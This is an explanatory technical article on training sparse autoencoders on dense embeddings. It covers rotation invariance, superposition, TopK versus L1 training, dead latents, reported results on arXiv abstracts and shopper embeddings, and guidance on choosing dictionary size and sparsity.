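# Sparse autoencoders on dense embeddings: recovering features and mapping how they interact

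## Dense embeddings and why their single dimensions are hard to interpret

An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes for a whole input, such as a sentence, a photograph or a customer's purchase history. Inputs with similar content get similar lists, so a search engine can find documents on a topic, or a shop can find products to recommend, by comparing these lists. A list usually has between a few hundred and a few thousand entries, each of which is one dimension of the embedding. Usually nobody can say what a single dimension stands for, although the whole list encodes the topic, the language and much else.

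A sparse autoencoder is a small additional network that rewrites each embedding as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. People can name many of these entries and then study which ones occur together, which are narrower cases of others, and how far a graph of these relations differs from what chance would produce. This work is motivated by the difficulty of interpreting the individual dimensions of an embedding. The difficulty has two causes, rotation and superposition, which need different solutions.

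### From word counts to dense vectors

The simplest way to turn a text into numbers is to count its words. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, the count vector has 50,000 dimensions, and a text of 200 words has non-zero values in at most 200 of them. A vector like this, with zeros almost everywhere, is called sparse. Each dimension counts one word, so its meaning is obvious. But a text about doctors and a text about physicians may share no non-zero dimensions.

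A dense vector has far fewer dimensions than a sparse one, and nearly all of them are non-zero on every input. Word embeddings show how a sparse representation can be compressed into a dense one. *RAND-WALK* (Arora, Li and colleagues, 2015) starts from a table that records, for every pair of words, the logarithm of how much more often the two appear near each other than expected by chance. The table has a column for every word in the vocabulary, but it can be approximated by giving each word a vector of about 300 dimensions. The dot product of two word vectors (the sum of their entry-by-entry products) is then close to the table's value for that pair. This compression gives related words overlapping vectors, but the dimensions are no longer labeled with particular words as the table's columns were.

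Encoders for whole texts get their dense vectors by contrastive training, in which the network sees pairs that belong together and pairs that do not. *GRACE* (2025), a paper on training text encoders, sets out the usual recipe. A training example consists of a query, one relevant document and several irrelevant ones. The encoder turns each into a vector, and the training loss, known as InfoNCE, is

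L = −log [ exp(s⁺/τ) / ( exp(s⁺/τ) + Σⱼ exp(sⱼ⁻/τ) ) ]

Here s⁺ is the cosine similarity between the query and its relevant document (their dot product divided by the product of their lengths), each sⱼ⁻ is the similarity between the query and an irrelevant document, and τ is a constant called the temperature. The loss falls when the query's vector moves towards its own document and away from the others. The irrelevant documents are often the other queries' documents in the same training batch, which saves computation. A low temperature magnifies small differences in similarity. *Giga-Embeddings* (2026), on a recent text encoder, uses a temperature of 0.02, at which a gap of 0.1 in cosine similarity changes a document's weight in the formula by a factor of e⁵, about 150.

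### Rotation

The loss depends on the vectors only through their similarities, and similarities do not change when the whole space turns. Take an orthogonal matrix Q, one with QᵀQ = I, which rotates or reflects the space without stretching it. Then

(Qx)·(Qy) = xᵀQᵀQy = x·y

for any two vectors x and y. Lengths stay the same as well, hence so do cosines. If some encoder reaches the lowest possible loss, then the same encoder followed by Q reaches it too, whatever Q may be. Where the encoder ends in a linear layer this is no abstract possibility: multiply that layer's weights by Q and the result is another network of the same architecture, just as good. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Non-negative Contrastive Learning*, state this as a theorem that covers any unconstrained loss built only on pairwise similarities or distances, InfoNCE included.

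Suppose an encoder places medical texts at (1, 0) and legal texts at (0, 1), so that each dimension corresponds to one subject. Rotating the plane by 45 degrees moves the medical texts to (0.71, 0.71) and the legal texts to (−0.71, 0.71). This leaves their similarities unchanged, but the second dimension is now high for both subjects. In a space of a thousand dimensions, almost every rotation has this effect. A feature, meaning a property of the input that the embedding encodes as a direction, typically contributes only about 1/√d of its size to each of the d coordinates, or about 3 per cent when d is 1,024.

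Retraining an embedding model shows that its individual dimensions are arbitrary. In *Rotations and Interpretability of Word Embeddings*, Zobnin (2017) trained the same 100-dimensional word-embedding model twice on the Russian Wikipedia and listed the words with the 50 highest and 50 lowest values on each dimension. The raw dimensions of the two models had few of these words in common. Zobnin then rotated each model onto its own principal axes, the directions along which the word vectors vary most, and the leading dimensions matched far better. The two runs had learned much the same geometry in different orientations, so a label for a raw dimension of the first would have been useless for the second.

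This argument does not apply to a "privileged basis". In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) call a set of axes privileged when something about the network makes features tend to line up with them. They use the word "neuron" only for a dimension of this sort. The most common cause is a nonlinearity that acts on each coordinate separately, such as ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero. ReLU can output the medical and legal vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) but never (−0.71, 0.71), which rules out the 45-degree turn. Hidden layers of a network often have such a function, but the final output of a text encoder usually does not.

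The optimiser, the rule that updates the weights during training, can also favour the axes. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, studied the residual stream of language models, the running vector that each layer of a transformer reads and adds to. They found that its coordinates are not interchangeable, contrary to what the rotation argument predicts. In a model of 200 million parameters, a typical layer had 20 to 60 coordinates out of 1,280 that took extreme values. They measured kurtosis, which describes how heavy the tails of a distribution are and should equal 3 if features point in random directions. The model's kurtosis was far higher, and dropped to almost exactly 3 when they applied a random rotation. They ruled out the normalisation layers and rounding error as causes, and suspected Adam, an optimiser that rescales each weight's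 update using the history of that weight's gradients. Caples and Neuhaus, in *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer*, then trained a small model of 12 million parameters with Adam and again with plain gradient descent plus momentum. With Adam, the kurtosis rose to more than 100 above the neutral value of 3. With gradient descent it stayed at about 3, though training took some sixteen times as many steps to reach the same loss.

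Encoders are also trained with Adam (*Giga-Embeddings* uses it, for example), so their axes may not be wholly arbitrary. But an axis with unusually large values does not necessarily have a single meaning, and neither experiment examined the output of an embedding model.

Matryoshka training weakens the argument more deliberately. Kusupati and colleagues (2022), in *Matryoshka Representation Learning*, apply the training loss to the first 8 coordinates alone, then the first 16, and so on, doubling up to 2,048, so that users can shorten an embedding and still use it. A rotation that mixes coordinate 5 with coordinate 500 now changes the short versions and raises their loss. A rotation among coordinates 1,025 to 2,048 leaves the loss unchanged, because those coordinates enter it only together. Talukder, Chlenski and Pe'er (2026), in *Objective-Specific Privileged Bases via Full-Prefix Matryoshka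 Learning*, describe this remaining freedom as rotation within blocks. If training supervises every length from 1 to the full dimension d, only the sign of each coordinate stays free. They prove that this recovers the ordered axes for linear models and leave contrastive losses to later work.

In practice, the coordinates do show some order. Kim and Joe (2026), in *Peeling the Matryoshka*, tested three text encoders with Matryoshka training, checking how often a concept's ten nearest neighbours belonged to its own category in a reference taxonomy. The leading coordinates did better than the same number of shuffled coordinates or coordinates from the end, but this result applies to groups of coordinates rather than single ones. *SpecMRL* (2026) notes that Matryoshka training does not explicitly order information across dimensions. With the standard prefix lengths, half of all coordinates lie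 in the last block, where they can still be rotated freely.

### Superposition

Rotation is only part of the problem. Embeddings also exhibit superposition, which means they store more features than they have dimensions, so no rotation can give each feature its own axis.

Researchers first noticed this problem in polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that was active on academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Superposition would explain such cases, and high-dimensional geometry allows it. A space of n dimensions holds only n directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with n.

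The smallest interesting case has three features, A, B and C, in two dimensions. Their directions are (1, 0), (−1/2, √3/2) and (−1/2, −√3/2), which point to the corners of an equilateral triangle. When several features are active, the embedding is the sum of their direction vectors, each multiplied by the feature's strength. At full strength, A adds +1 to the first dimension, while B and C each add −1/2. A value of −1/2 on that dimension could therefore mean B at full strength, C at full strength, or both at half strength. Rotating the axes does not help, because two axes cannot give three features one each.

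A simple way to read the features from the embedding is to take its dot product with each feature's direction and set negative values to zero. The table shows the results.

| Active features and strengths | Embedding | Dot products with A, B, C | Reading after zeroing negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A at 1 | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | A at 1 |
| A at 1, B at 1 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | A at 0.5, B at 0.5 |
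| A at 1, B at 0.4 | (0.8, 0.35) | 0.8, −0.1, −0.7 | A at 0.8 |
| A, B and C at 1 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | nothing |
| none | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | nothing |

The reading recovers a single active feature exactly. When two features are active at equal strength, it identifies the right pair but gives each half its true strength. When one of the two is much weaker, it reads as zero. If strengths are never negative and at most two features are active, every point in the plane corresponds to exactly one combination, so a better procedure could recover the correct strengths in both two-feature cases. No procedure works with three active features, because any strength common to all three cancels out. If all three are equally strong, the embedding is the same as that of an empty input.

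So recovery depends on sparsity, meaning that each feature is absent most of the time. Suppose each of the three features is active on 1 per cent of inputs, independently of the others. Two or more then coincide on about three inputs in ten thousand, and all three on one in a million. The two-dimensional code therefore rarely fails, and can represent the third feature with little loss of accuracy. Compressed sensing is the general version of this problem, in which a long vector can be recovered from its projection into a shorter one if most of its entries are zero. Exact recovery is computationally hard in general, as Bricken and colleagues note, and practical methods approximate it.

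Elhage and colleagues built toy networks to test whether training produces such codes. Each network compressed a list of artificial features into fewer dimensions and then tried to rebuild the list, with a ReLU at the end. In one experiment, the network had two dimensions for five features of differing importance. When the features were always active, it stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was zero 80 per cent of the time, it stored four, in two opposed pairs. At 90 per cent, it stored all five, as a pentagon. Larger versions also produced triangles and tetrahedra. A purely linear network never stored more features than it had dimensions, because interference between overlapping features would have added more error than storing an extra feature removed.

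The ReLU matters to the toy network's result because it removes small or negative interference. This is a reason for caution about embeddings, since a search engine uses the raw dot product, which includes that interference. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear what carries over to real networks, though they expect that superposition can occur in word embeddings too. Arora and colleagues provide some support by citing a finding that the several senses of a word like "bank" are added together in its single vector.

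A polysemantic neuron does not prove superposition either. Bricken and colleagues give a counterexample with one on-off neuron and four features that never occur together, each of which predicts a different next word. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the average loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If it fires for two, the loss falls to ln 2, about 0.7, so training favors the mixed neuron even though the representation is as sparse as it could be. InfoNCE has the same mathematical form as that loss, with candidate documents in place of next words, so training may also favor mixed neurons in text encoders, although the experiments behind the argument were on language models.

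### Earlier attempts at readable embeddings

Attempts to make single dimensions easier to interpret predate the current interest in sparse autoencoders, and they fall roughly into two groups, those that rotate the vectors and those that make them sparse.

Zobnin rotated the embedding space to its principal axes and found groups of words on the leading ones, such as function words, foreign words, surnames and names of Wikipedia contributors. He scored a dimension as interpretable when similar words have similar values on it, and proved that the total score over all dimensions is the same for every rotation, so making some dimensions more interpretable makes others less so. Independent component analysis, a related method that looks for components that are as statistically independent as possible, is still in use. *Structure Retention in Embedding Spaces as a Predictor of Benchmark Performance*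 (2026) applies it to current text encoders and interprets each component using the words that score highest and lowest on it. In a Finnish translation task, one component's words were related to Finnish and translation, though the match was imperfect.

Zobnin's survey lists non-negative sparse word embeddings from 2012 and sparse autoencoding of word vectors from 2016. Wang and colleagues applied the idea to contrastive training by putting a ReLU on the encoder's output. On image data, about 90 per cent of the dimensions were then zero for any given picture, and the pictures that activated a dimension had much more in common than before. However, some dimensions became permanently inactive, in one case 86 out of 512. A follow-up, *Bayesian Gated Non-Negative Contrastive Learning* (2026), reports that features common to many inputs are still a problem.

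Other researchers design embeddings whose dimensions are interpretable from the start. In one family of methods, which includes *Interpretable Text Embeddings Based on Hierarchical Questions* (2026), each dimension is the answer to a yes-or-no question about the text.

These methods either replace the encoder or keep its original number of dimensions. They are of limited use to someone who has a few million embeddings from an existing model and suspects that the embeddings hold more features than dimensions.

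### How many dimensions text embeddings use

Measurements on current text encoders are consistent with information being spread thinly over many coordinates. In *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings*, Tsukagoshi and Sasano (2025) removed dimensions from embeddings and measured how well they still worked. Keeping only the first quarter of the dimensions reduced performance very little on classification, clustering, retrieval and similarity tasks, and keeping a random quarter worked about as well. If each feature had its own coordinate, randomly removing three quarters of the coordinates would delete about three quarters of the features.

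How many dimensions an embedding can lose without performing much worse depends on the task. Several of the classification tasks only require deciding whether a review is positive or a comment is toxic, which takes little information. In classification, gte-Qwen2, an encoder with 3,584 dimensions, scored 76.34 with only two dimensions left, while E5-large, a smaller encoder, scored 75.69 with all 1,024. Retrieval requires telling apart documents that differ in detail, and scores there fell steadily as dimensions were removed. Even so, gte-Qwen2 lost only about 1.5 points when cut to 512 dimensions. Encoders also differ in how well they tolerate the cuts: at 128 dimensions, E5-large's clustering score dropped by about 13 points, while gte-Qwen2's dropped by 0.8.

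Tsukagoshi and Sasano also estimated intrinsic dimension, the number of independent ways in which embeddings vary around a typical point. Their method compares each embedding's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. On 10,000 Wikipedia passages, the estimates for models that take a task prompt ranged from about 11 to 81, although the embeddings had up to 4,096 dimensions. The estimates were lowest with clustering prompts and mostly highest with search query prompts.

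An intrinsic dimension of only a few dozen is compatible with an encoder using superposition to represent thousands of features. In the triangle example, if only one of A, B and C is ever active, all embeddings lie on three rays from the origin. Around any point on a ray, an embedding can vary only along that ray, so the intrinsic dimension is 1, even though the space has two dimensions and holds three features. A low estimate means that few things vary at once near any given text. It doesn't limit the number of features across all texts, nor does it show that there are many.

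### The assumption that features are directions which add

Everything done with sparse autoencoders rests on an assumption about form: an embedding x is approximately

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

where b is a fixed offset, each d is the direction of one feature, and each f is that feature's strength on the input in question, zero for most features most of the time. The feature itself may be an intricate function of the text. Only the last step, from strengths to vector, has to be a plain sum.

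There are decent grounds for treating an embedding as a sum of features, each with its own direction. Word vectors have long allowed arithmetic such as "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives roughly "queen", which works only if something like gender corresponds to a fixed direction that adds to the rest. Networks also consist largely of linear operations, which can pick out a feature in one step if it lies along a direction. Many sentence encoders produce their output by averaging one vector per word or word fragment. Because averaging preserves sums, *Mechanistic Decomposition of Sentence Representations* (2025) can split these vectors into features and follow the features through the average. Bricken and colleagues take no position on whether networks are fundamentally made of such features or whether the sum is just a convenient description. Separate tests are needed to check whether the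 entries of a learned dictionary match real features.

Cosine similarity ignores length, and many systems scale every embedding to length 1, which is a mild departure from the formula. After scaling, two equally strong features at right angles each have strength 0.71, while either alone would have strength 1. Scaling doesn't change the features' directions, but it makes each feature's strength depend on what else the text contains.

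Features that need several dimensions at once pose a more serious problem. Examples include circular quantities, such as angles or the month of the year. A network can store an angle θ as the pair (cos θ, sin θ), and encoding months this way keeps December next to January. *Learning Symmetric Embeddings for Equivariant World Models* (2022) shows that the joint angles of a robot arm appear as a ring in a two-dimensional part of the representation. That network had symmetry built into its design, so the result shows that rings can form but is little evidence of how often they form in text encoders.

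When months are arranged on a ring, no single direction means "month". Each month is identified by its angle on the ring rather than by the strength of a feature, and opposite months cancel, so January plus July gives zero. A sparse autoencoder can still reconstruct the points by using several directions around the ring, each covering an arc. The reconstruction may be excellent, and every direction may have a sensible name, such as "winter months" or "around June". But the dictionary would list these directions as separate features, and their cyclic order would show up only in how they relate to one another.

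## Training a sparse autoencoder on embeddings

A sparse autoencoder learns its dictionary of directions from a collection of embeddings alone, with no features specified in advance. It is a network with one hidden layer, whose n units are called latents. Usually n is several times the embedding's dimension, but only a few latents may be non-zero on any one input. Training adjusts the weights until those few are enough to reconstruct the embedding. A direction enters the dictionary if using it lowers the reconstruction error on enough embeddings.

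Most of the current training method comes from *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour et al., 2024), which describes work at OpenAI on the internal activations of the language models GPT-2 and GPT-4. Two months later, *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Wu et al., 2024) was one of the first studies to apply the method to text embeddings.

### One pass through the network

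The first step is to run the embedding model over the corpus once and store the vectors, since the autoencoder trains only on these. The vectors are then centred and scaled. Centring subtracts the average embedding, so that no latent has to represent what all the documents have in common. Scaling methods vary. O'Neill and colleagues bring the embeddings to zero mean and unit variance. *Beyond Top Words* (Joh and Yu, 2026) standardises each dimension separately. Gao and colleagues subtract the mean of each vector's coordinates from that vector, then set its length to 1. Standardising each dimension stretches the space, so the learned directions and the angles between them apply to the stretched space. Anyone who wants to use them in an existing search engine has to undo the scaling first.

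For a prepared embedding x, the encoder computes a code f and the decoder turns the code into a reconstruction x̂:

f = TopK( W(x − b) )

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

The matrix W has one row for each latent, and the dot product of that row with x − b is the latent's pre-activation. TopK keeps the k largest pre-activations and sets the rest to zero. Each surviving value multiplies its latent's decoder direction d, and the sum of these, plus the offset b, is the reconstruction. Many implementations also apply a ReLU so that no value in the code is negative, though Gao and colleagues found that this made no visible difference to training, because the k largest values are nearly always positive anyway. Training minimises the squared error

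L_rec = ‖x − x̂‖²

averaged over a batch of embeddings. Some later designs add a term that protects search rankings, or several nested reconstruction terms that build a hierarchy into the dictionary.

The triangle of features A, B and C, with directions (1, 0), (−1/2, √3/2) and (−1/2, −√3/2), is a dictionary small enough to work through by hand. Let the encoder's rows equal these directions, with b = 0 and k = 1. For x = (0.9, 0.1), the pre-activations are 0.90, −0.36 and −0.54. TopK keeps only the largest, so the code is (0.9, 0, 0) and the reconstruction is (0.9, 0). The squared error is 0² + 0.1² = 0.01, about 1.2 per cent of the squared length of x.

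With k = 2 an exact code exists, roughly 0.96 on the first latent and 0.12 on the second. This encoder would miss it because x has a negative dot product with the second direction. To find the exact code, the second row of W would have to be about (0, 1.15), which points away from its own decoder direction, and the first row would need a small correction too. Trained encoders do drift away from their decoders. In one of their machine-learning models, O'Neill and colleagues measured an average cosine similarity of only 0.57 between a latent's encoder row and its decoder direction, and they take this as a reason to keep the two sets of weights separate. *Aligning Sentence Embeddings to Human Concepts via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) instead uses the same weights for both, as a regulariser. That roughly halves the number of parameters, which may be worthwhile when data are scarce.

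### TopK and the L1 penalty

Earlier sparse autoencoders, including the one of Bricken and colleagues, did not fix the number of active latents. They used a ReLU and added a penalty on the total activation, known as an L1 penalty:

f = ReLU( W(x − b) + c )

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

Here c is a second set of learned offsets, one per latent, and λ sets the strength of the activation penalty. The penalty drives weak activations to zero, as intended, but it also lowers strong ones, an effect called shrinkage. In the example above, if only the first latent is active, the loss is (0.9 − f)² + 0.01 + λf, which is lowest at f = 0.9 − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, the best activation is 0.8, although the embedding contains 0.9 of that direction, and the squared error doubles to 0.02. Shrinkage reduces weak features by a larger proportion than strong ones. TopK has no activation penalty, so it returns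 0.9.

Halving every activation and doubling the length of every decoder direction would also lower the penalty, and so the loss, without changing the reconstruction. Implementations prevent this by fixing each decoder direction at length 1. O'Neill and colleagues keep this rule in their TopK models, where it at least makes the activations of different latents comparable.

TopK is also more convenient than an L1 penalty, because the user sets the number of active latents directly, as k, instead of trying values of λ until the average number is right. Gao and colleagues found that TopK also had lower error than ReLU with L1 at the same sparsity, and that the gap grew with the number of latents, though their evidence is all from language models.

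With a fixed k, a two-line abstract about one galaxy gets as many latents as a review of a whole field. A variant called BatchTopK instead keeps the B·k largest activations across a batch of B embeddings, so some embeddings get more than k and others fewer. *Decoding Dense Embeddings* (2025) applies it to the embeddings of a search model, and Benson, Yang and Reichstein (2026), in *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, apply it to vectors that describe ten-metre squares of the Earth's surface from satellite data. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the selection within the batch, so that a document's code doesn't depend on which other documents are processed with it.

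### Dead latents

A latent outside the top k contributes nothing to the reconstruction, so the loss has no gradient with respect to its weights. A latent that stays outside the top k on every embedding never learns and is called dead. Gao and colleagues saw up to 90 per cent of latents die without countermeasures. With two countermeasures, only 7 per cent of the 16 million latents in their largest autoencoder were dead.

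One of the two is to start training with each encoder row equal to its decoder direction. The other is an auxiliary loss. Write e = x − x̂ for the error that the live latents leave behind. Among the dead latents, pick the k_aux with the largest pre-activations, call those pre-activations g, and decode them alone:

ê = sum of gⱼdⱼ over the chosen dead latents

L_aux = ‖e − ê‖²

L = L_rec + α·L_aux

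Dead latents are thus trained to predict the remaining error, which gives them the gradient they were missing, as *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) explains for a related kind of network. In the worked example the error is (0, 0.1), so training would turn a dead latent's decoder direction towards the positive second axis. Once the latent has changed enough, it may enter the top k on some embeddings, and from then on the main loss trains it. O'Neill and colleagues set α to 1/32 and k_aux to 2k, and they count a latent as dead if it has not fired during one full pass through the data.

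They report that dead latents appeared only in the models with k = 16 and were all gone by the end of training. Their table of firing rates casts doubt on this for at least one model. For k = 16 and n = 12,288 on the astrophysics abstracts, the average log10 firing rate is −6.27. A latent that fires on only one of the 271,492 abstracts has a log rate of −5.43, so the average could not be as low as −6.27 if every latent fired at least once. Many latents in this model probably never fired. The same settings on the machine-learning abstracts give an unremarkable average of −3.64.

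Dead latents seem to be mainly a problem at low k. In *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a test on artificial data, BatchTopK autoencoders with about 15 active latents had more dead latents than denser autoencoders, despite the auxiliary loss, and those with a built-in hierarchy had even more. Many of these latents still fired occasionally, but rarely enough to count as dead under the usual definition. Plotting the firing rates of all latents after training is therefore safer than relying on a count of dead ones.

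### The astrophysics and machine-learning abstracts

O'Neill and colleagues embedded the abstracts of about 272,000 astrophysics papers and 153,000 machine-learning papers from the preprint server arXiv. They used OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, which returns 1,536 numbers per text, and trained separate autoencoders on the two collections. They varied k from 16 to 128 and n from 3,072 to 12,288, which is two to eight times the embedding's dimension. They trained each model for about 13,200 steps with the Adam optimiser, using 1,024 abstracts per step.

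They measure success by a normalised error, which divides the squared error by the error of always guessing the average embedding. An error of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and 1 means the autoencoder does no better than guessing the average. The table gives the results for astrophysics.

| k | Error at n = 3,072 | Error at n = 6,144 | Error at n = 12,288 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.226 | 0.213 | 0.196 |
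| 32 | 0.182 | 0.160 | 0.152 |
| 64 | 0.142 | 0.126 | 0.115 |
| 128 | 0.111 | 0.105 | 0.094 |

The smallest model accounts for 77 per cent of the variation among the embeddings and the largest for 91 per cent. The errors for the machine-learning abstracts are nearly the same, falling from 0.228 to 0.094. Most of the improvement comes from increasing k. At k = 16, quadrupling the number of latents lowers the error by 14 per cent, while doubling k at n = 3,072 lowers it by 20 per cent.

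For a fixed k, the error follows a power law in the number of latents, L(n) = c·n^(−α), with α between 0.12 and 0.18. On astrophysics with k = 16, the fit is 0.61·n^(−0.12). Doubling n therefore reduces the error by only 8 to 12 per cent. Halving the error by increasing n alone would take about 50 times as many latents at the largest α and over 300 times as many at the smallest. The fits are good, but each rests on five values of n, and at k = 128 the astrophysics error rises slightly between 4,608 and 6,144 latents. The error also falls as a power of training compute, with exponents from −0.11 to −0.16, so ten times the compute reduces it by 22 to 31 per cent.

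A lower error at larger n is also weaker evidence of a better dictionary than it looks. As Gao and colleagues point out, a wider dictionary loosens the bottleneck, because the choice of which latents to activate itself carries information. Choosing 16 latents out of 3,072 conveys about 141 bits, and choosing 16 out of 12,288 conveys about 173. In their extreme case of unlimited latents, k = 1 is enough for perfect reconstruction, because some direction always lies right next to the embedding. Such a dictionary has found no structure in the embeddings.

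O'Neill and colleagues did not test the reconstructed embeddings on standard retrieval or classification tasks, leaving this for later work. An error of 0.1 may make it harder to tell apart two papers on the same star, even if it does not affect sorting papers by subfield.

### Few documents, many passes

A language model produces a vector for every token, so a corpus of ordinary size yields billions of training examples. Gao and colleagues trained their 16-million-latent autoencoder on 40 billion tokens, or 2,500 vectors per latent. An embedding model produces only one vector per document, so O'Neill and colleagues had about 88 astrophysics abstracts per latent in their narrowest models and 22 in their widest.

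With so few examples, training required many passes over the data. At 1,024 abstracts per step, 13,200 steps is about 50 passes through the astrophysics collection and 88 through the machine-learning one.

The latents themselves also come out different. A latent trained on tokens can mark a single word or a closing bracket. One trained on document embeddings responds to something about the whole text, and Ye, O'Neill and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Dense Text Embeddings Reveal Hierarchical Feature Sub-Structure*, a workshop version of the same study, accordingly call them document-level features. It cannot point to the sentence responsible. (Pooling token-level latents over a document is another way to get a sparse description of the whole text, and keeps the link to its words.)

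With N documents, n latents and k active latents per document, the average latent is active on N·k/n documents, which is an estimate of how much evidence there is for each latent. For astrophysics with k = 16 and n = 3,072, this is 272,000 × 16 / 3,072, or about 1,400 documents. With n = 12,288 it is about 350, and for machine learning at the same settings it is about 200. The typical latent is active on fewer documents than the average, because a few latents fire very often. For the 3,072-latent astrophysics model, the average log firing rate corresponds to only about 520 abstracts.

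Repeated passes over a small collection may lead the autoencoder to memorise documents. If n equals the number of training documents and k = 1, the dictionary can store every document as its own direction and reach zero training error, but it can only approximate a new document by the nearest stored one. Real models are far from this extreme, but some are closer than others. The widest model of O'Neill and colleagues has about 38 million weights, and the embeddings of the machine-learning collection it trained on contain 235 million numbers. The widest dictionary that Joh and Yu tried has 20,480 latents for embeddings of 4,096 dimensions, which gives 168 million parameters if the encoder and decoder weights are separate. One of their collections, 46,985 abstracts from the Web of Science database, has embeddings containing only 192 million numbers.

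The remedy is to set some documents aside before training and measure the error on those. O'Neill and colleagues describe no such split and give no reconstruction error for unseen abstracts, so their figures may be somewhat too good. The difference between the error on training abstracts and on unseen ones is probably small for the models with 3,072 latents, because most of those latents had hundreds of abstracts to learn from. For the models with 12,288 latents the difference is unknown, and part of the measured gain from widening the dictionary could come from memorizing the training abstracts. Benson and colleagues, by contrast, compute their errors on test pixels. Anyone repeating this on documents should also keep near-duplicates, such as two versions of one report, on the same side of the split, and compute the mean and scale from the training part alone.

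### Comparison with simpler methods

Sparse autoencoders take more effort to train than older ways of decomposing vectors, so it matters whether they find anything the older methods miss. To find out, someone has to know the right answer in advance. Kozaczuk, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *User Embeddings are Superpositions of Interpretable Behavioral Modes*, a study from Amazon, built such a case out of artificial shoppers. Each shopper mixes a few behavioural modes, such as "gym regular" or "coffee connoisseur". If a shopper's embedding is the average of the embeddings of everything bought, then in expectation it is

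u ≈ w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + …

where w₁ is the share of purchases made in the first mode and d₁ is the average embedding of such purchases. For embeddings of this kind the sum of directions follows from the averaging and needs no separate assumption.

They defined 75 modes and gave each of 100,000 shoppers between two and six of them. A language model then wrote the purchase histories, in which 5 to 20 per cent of orders were noise. They projected the embeddings down to between 16 and 128 dimensions, which ranged from severe superposition to almost none. The autoencoder had 300 latents, a ReLU and an L1 penalty, which they tuned so that the average number of active latents matched the true number of modes. They compared it with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds orthogonal directions of greatest variance; independent component analysis (ICA); non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), which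 allows only non-negative parts and so needs shifted data; and k-means, which describes each shopper by closeness to cluster centres. They counted a mode as recovered if some component had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its true direction.

The autoencoder recovered most modes at every dimension. PCA never recovered more than 9 per cent, because its directions must be orthogonal and the true ones overlap. NMF did worse than the autoencoder at every dimension. K-means found about 80 per cent of the modes regardless of dimension, which matched the autoencoder at 16 dimensions. Up to 24 dimensions, it also estimated each shopper's mixture as well as the autoencoder did, or slightly better. From 48 dimensions upwards, ICA estimated the mixtures best, though it recovered fewer of the directions.

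Kozaczuk and colleagues then replaced the plain average with the more realistic output of a trained transformer. On these embeddings, the older methods fell much further behind. The table compares the two kinds of embedding at 256 dimensions. The last column gives the average cosine similarity between a shopper's estimated and true mixtures.

| Method | Modes recovered, averaged embeddings | Modes recovered, transformer embeddings | Match with true mixture, transformer embeddings |
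|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 100% | 97% | 0.58 |
| ICA | 95% | 59% | 0.53 |
| K-means | 79% | 52% | 0.45 |

The comparison slightly favoured the autoencoder, which had 300 components while the others had at most 75. With 512 centres, k-means recovered more directions than the autoencoder at up to 48 dimensions, but its estimates of the mixtures were still worse.

The differences are smaller on real data. Kozaczuk and colleagues used the purchases of about 5,000 American consumers to try to identify people who had recently had a child or moved house. The autoencoder's highest-ranked users included 5.3 times as many of these people as expected by chance, compared with 4.8 times for ICA and 4.3 for k-means. On film ratings from the MovieLens website, they found no significant difference in ranking between the autoencoder and k-means, although the autoencoder's codes left 3 to 4 per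 cent of the variation unexplained, compared with 11 to 14 per cent for k-means. K-means may well be enough for someone who only needs to retrieve groups of similar users.

The evidence for a learned dictionary is clearer on satellite embeddings of 64 and 128 dimensions, at least for reconstruction. Benson and colleagues compared three kinds of sparse autoencoder with PCA, ICA and NMF at the same number of active components, and all three autoencoders had lower error. Part of that advantage arises because the autoencoders could use different components for each pixel, while PCA had to use the same leading ones for every pixel. To separate this effect from the benefit of learning the directions, they also trained an autoencoder with random, fixed decoder directions, so that only the encoder learned. It had the same freedom to choose components, but on one of the two datasets it left eight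 times as much variation unexplained as the autoencoders with learned decoders did.

### Choosing k and n

The right k depends on the use. Joh and Yu trained autoencoders on newsgroup posts, Reuters news stories and scientific abstracts, with k from 4 to 512 and between 64 and 20,480 latents. They tested whether a short label for a latent predicts where it fires, and whether topics built from the codes match the documents' known categories. The two goals conflict. On the newsgroup posts, with 2,048 latents, raising k from 8 to 32 cut the share of latents with reliable labels from 35 to 14 per cent, but raised the score for matching the true newsgroups from 0.56 to 0.66 out of 1. Joh and Yu settled on two autoencoders, one with k = 16 to describe the topics and one with k = 256 to work out how much of each topic a document contains.

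A k of 8 to 32 is a sensible start for a dictionary that people will read. A larger k is better when the codes feed another program and fidelity matters more than labels. Even then, k should stay well below the number of dimensions, because Gao and colleagues note that reconstruction becomes trivial as k approaches that number.

The choice of n should start from N·k/n, the average number of documents on which a latent fires. With 10,000 documents and k = 16, that average is 52 for a dictionary of 3,072 latents and about 310 for one of 512. When they describe topics, Joh and Yu discard any latent that fires on fewer than 30 documents. In their widest dictionary with k = 4, each latent fires on an average of just 9 Web of Science abstracts, and very wide dictionaries with very small k were among their worst at matching known categories. An average in the hundreds is a reasonable target, and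 checking the firing rates shows how many latents fall far below it.

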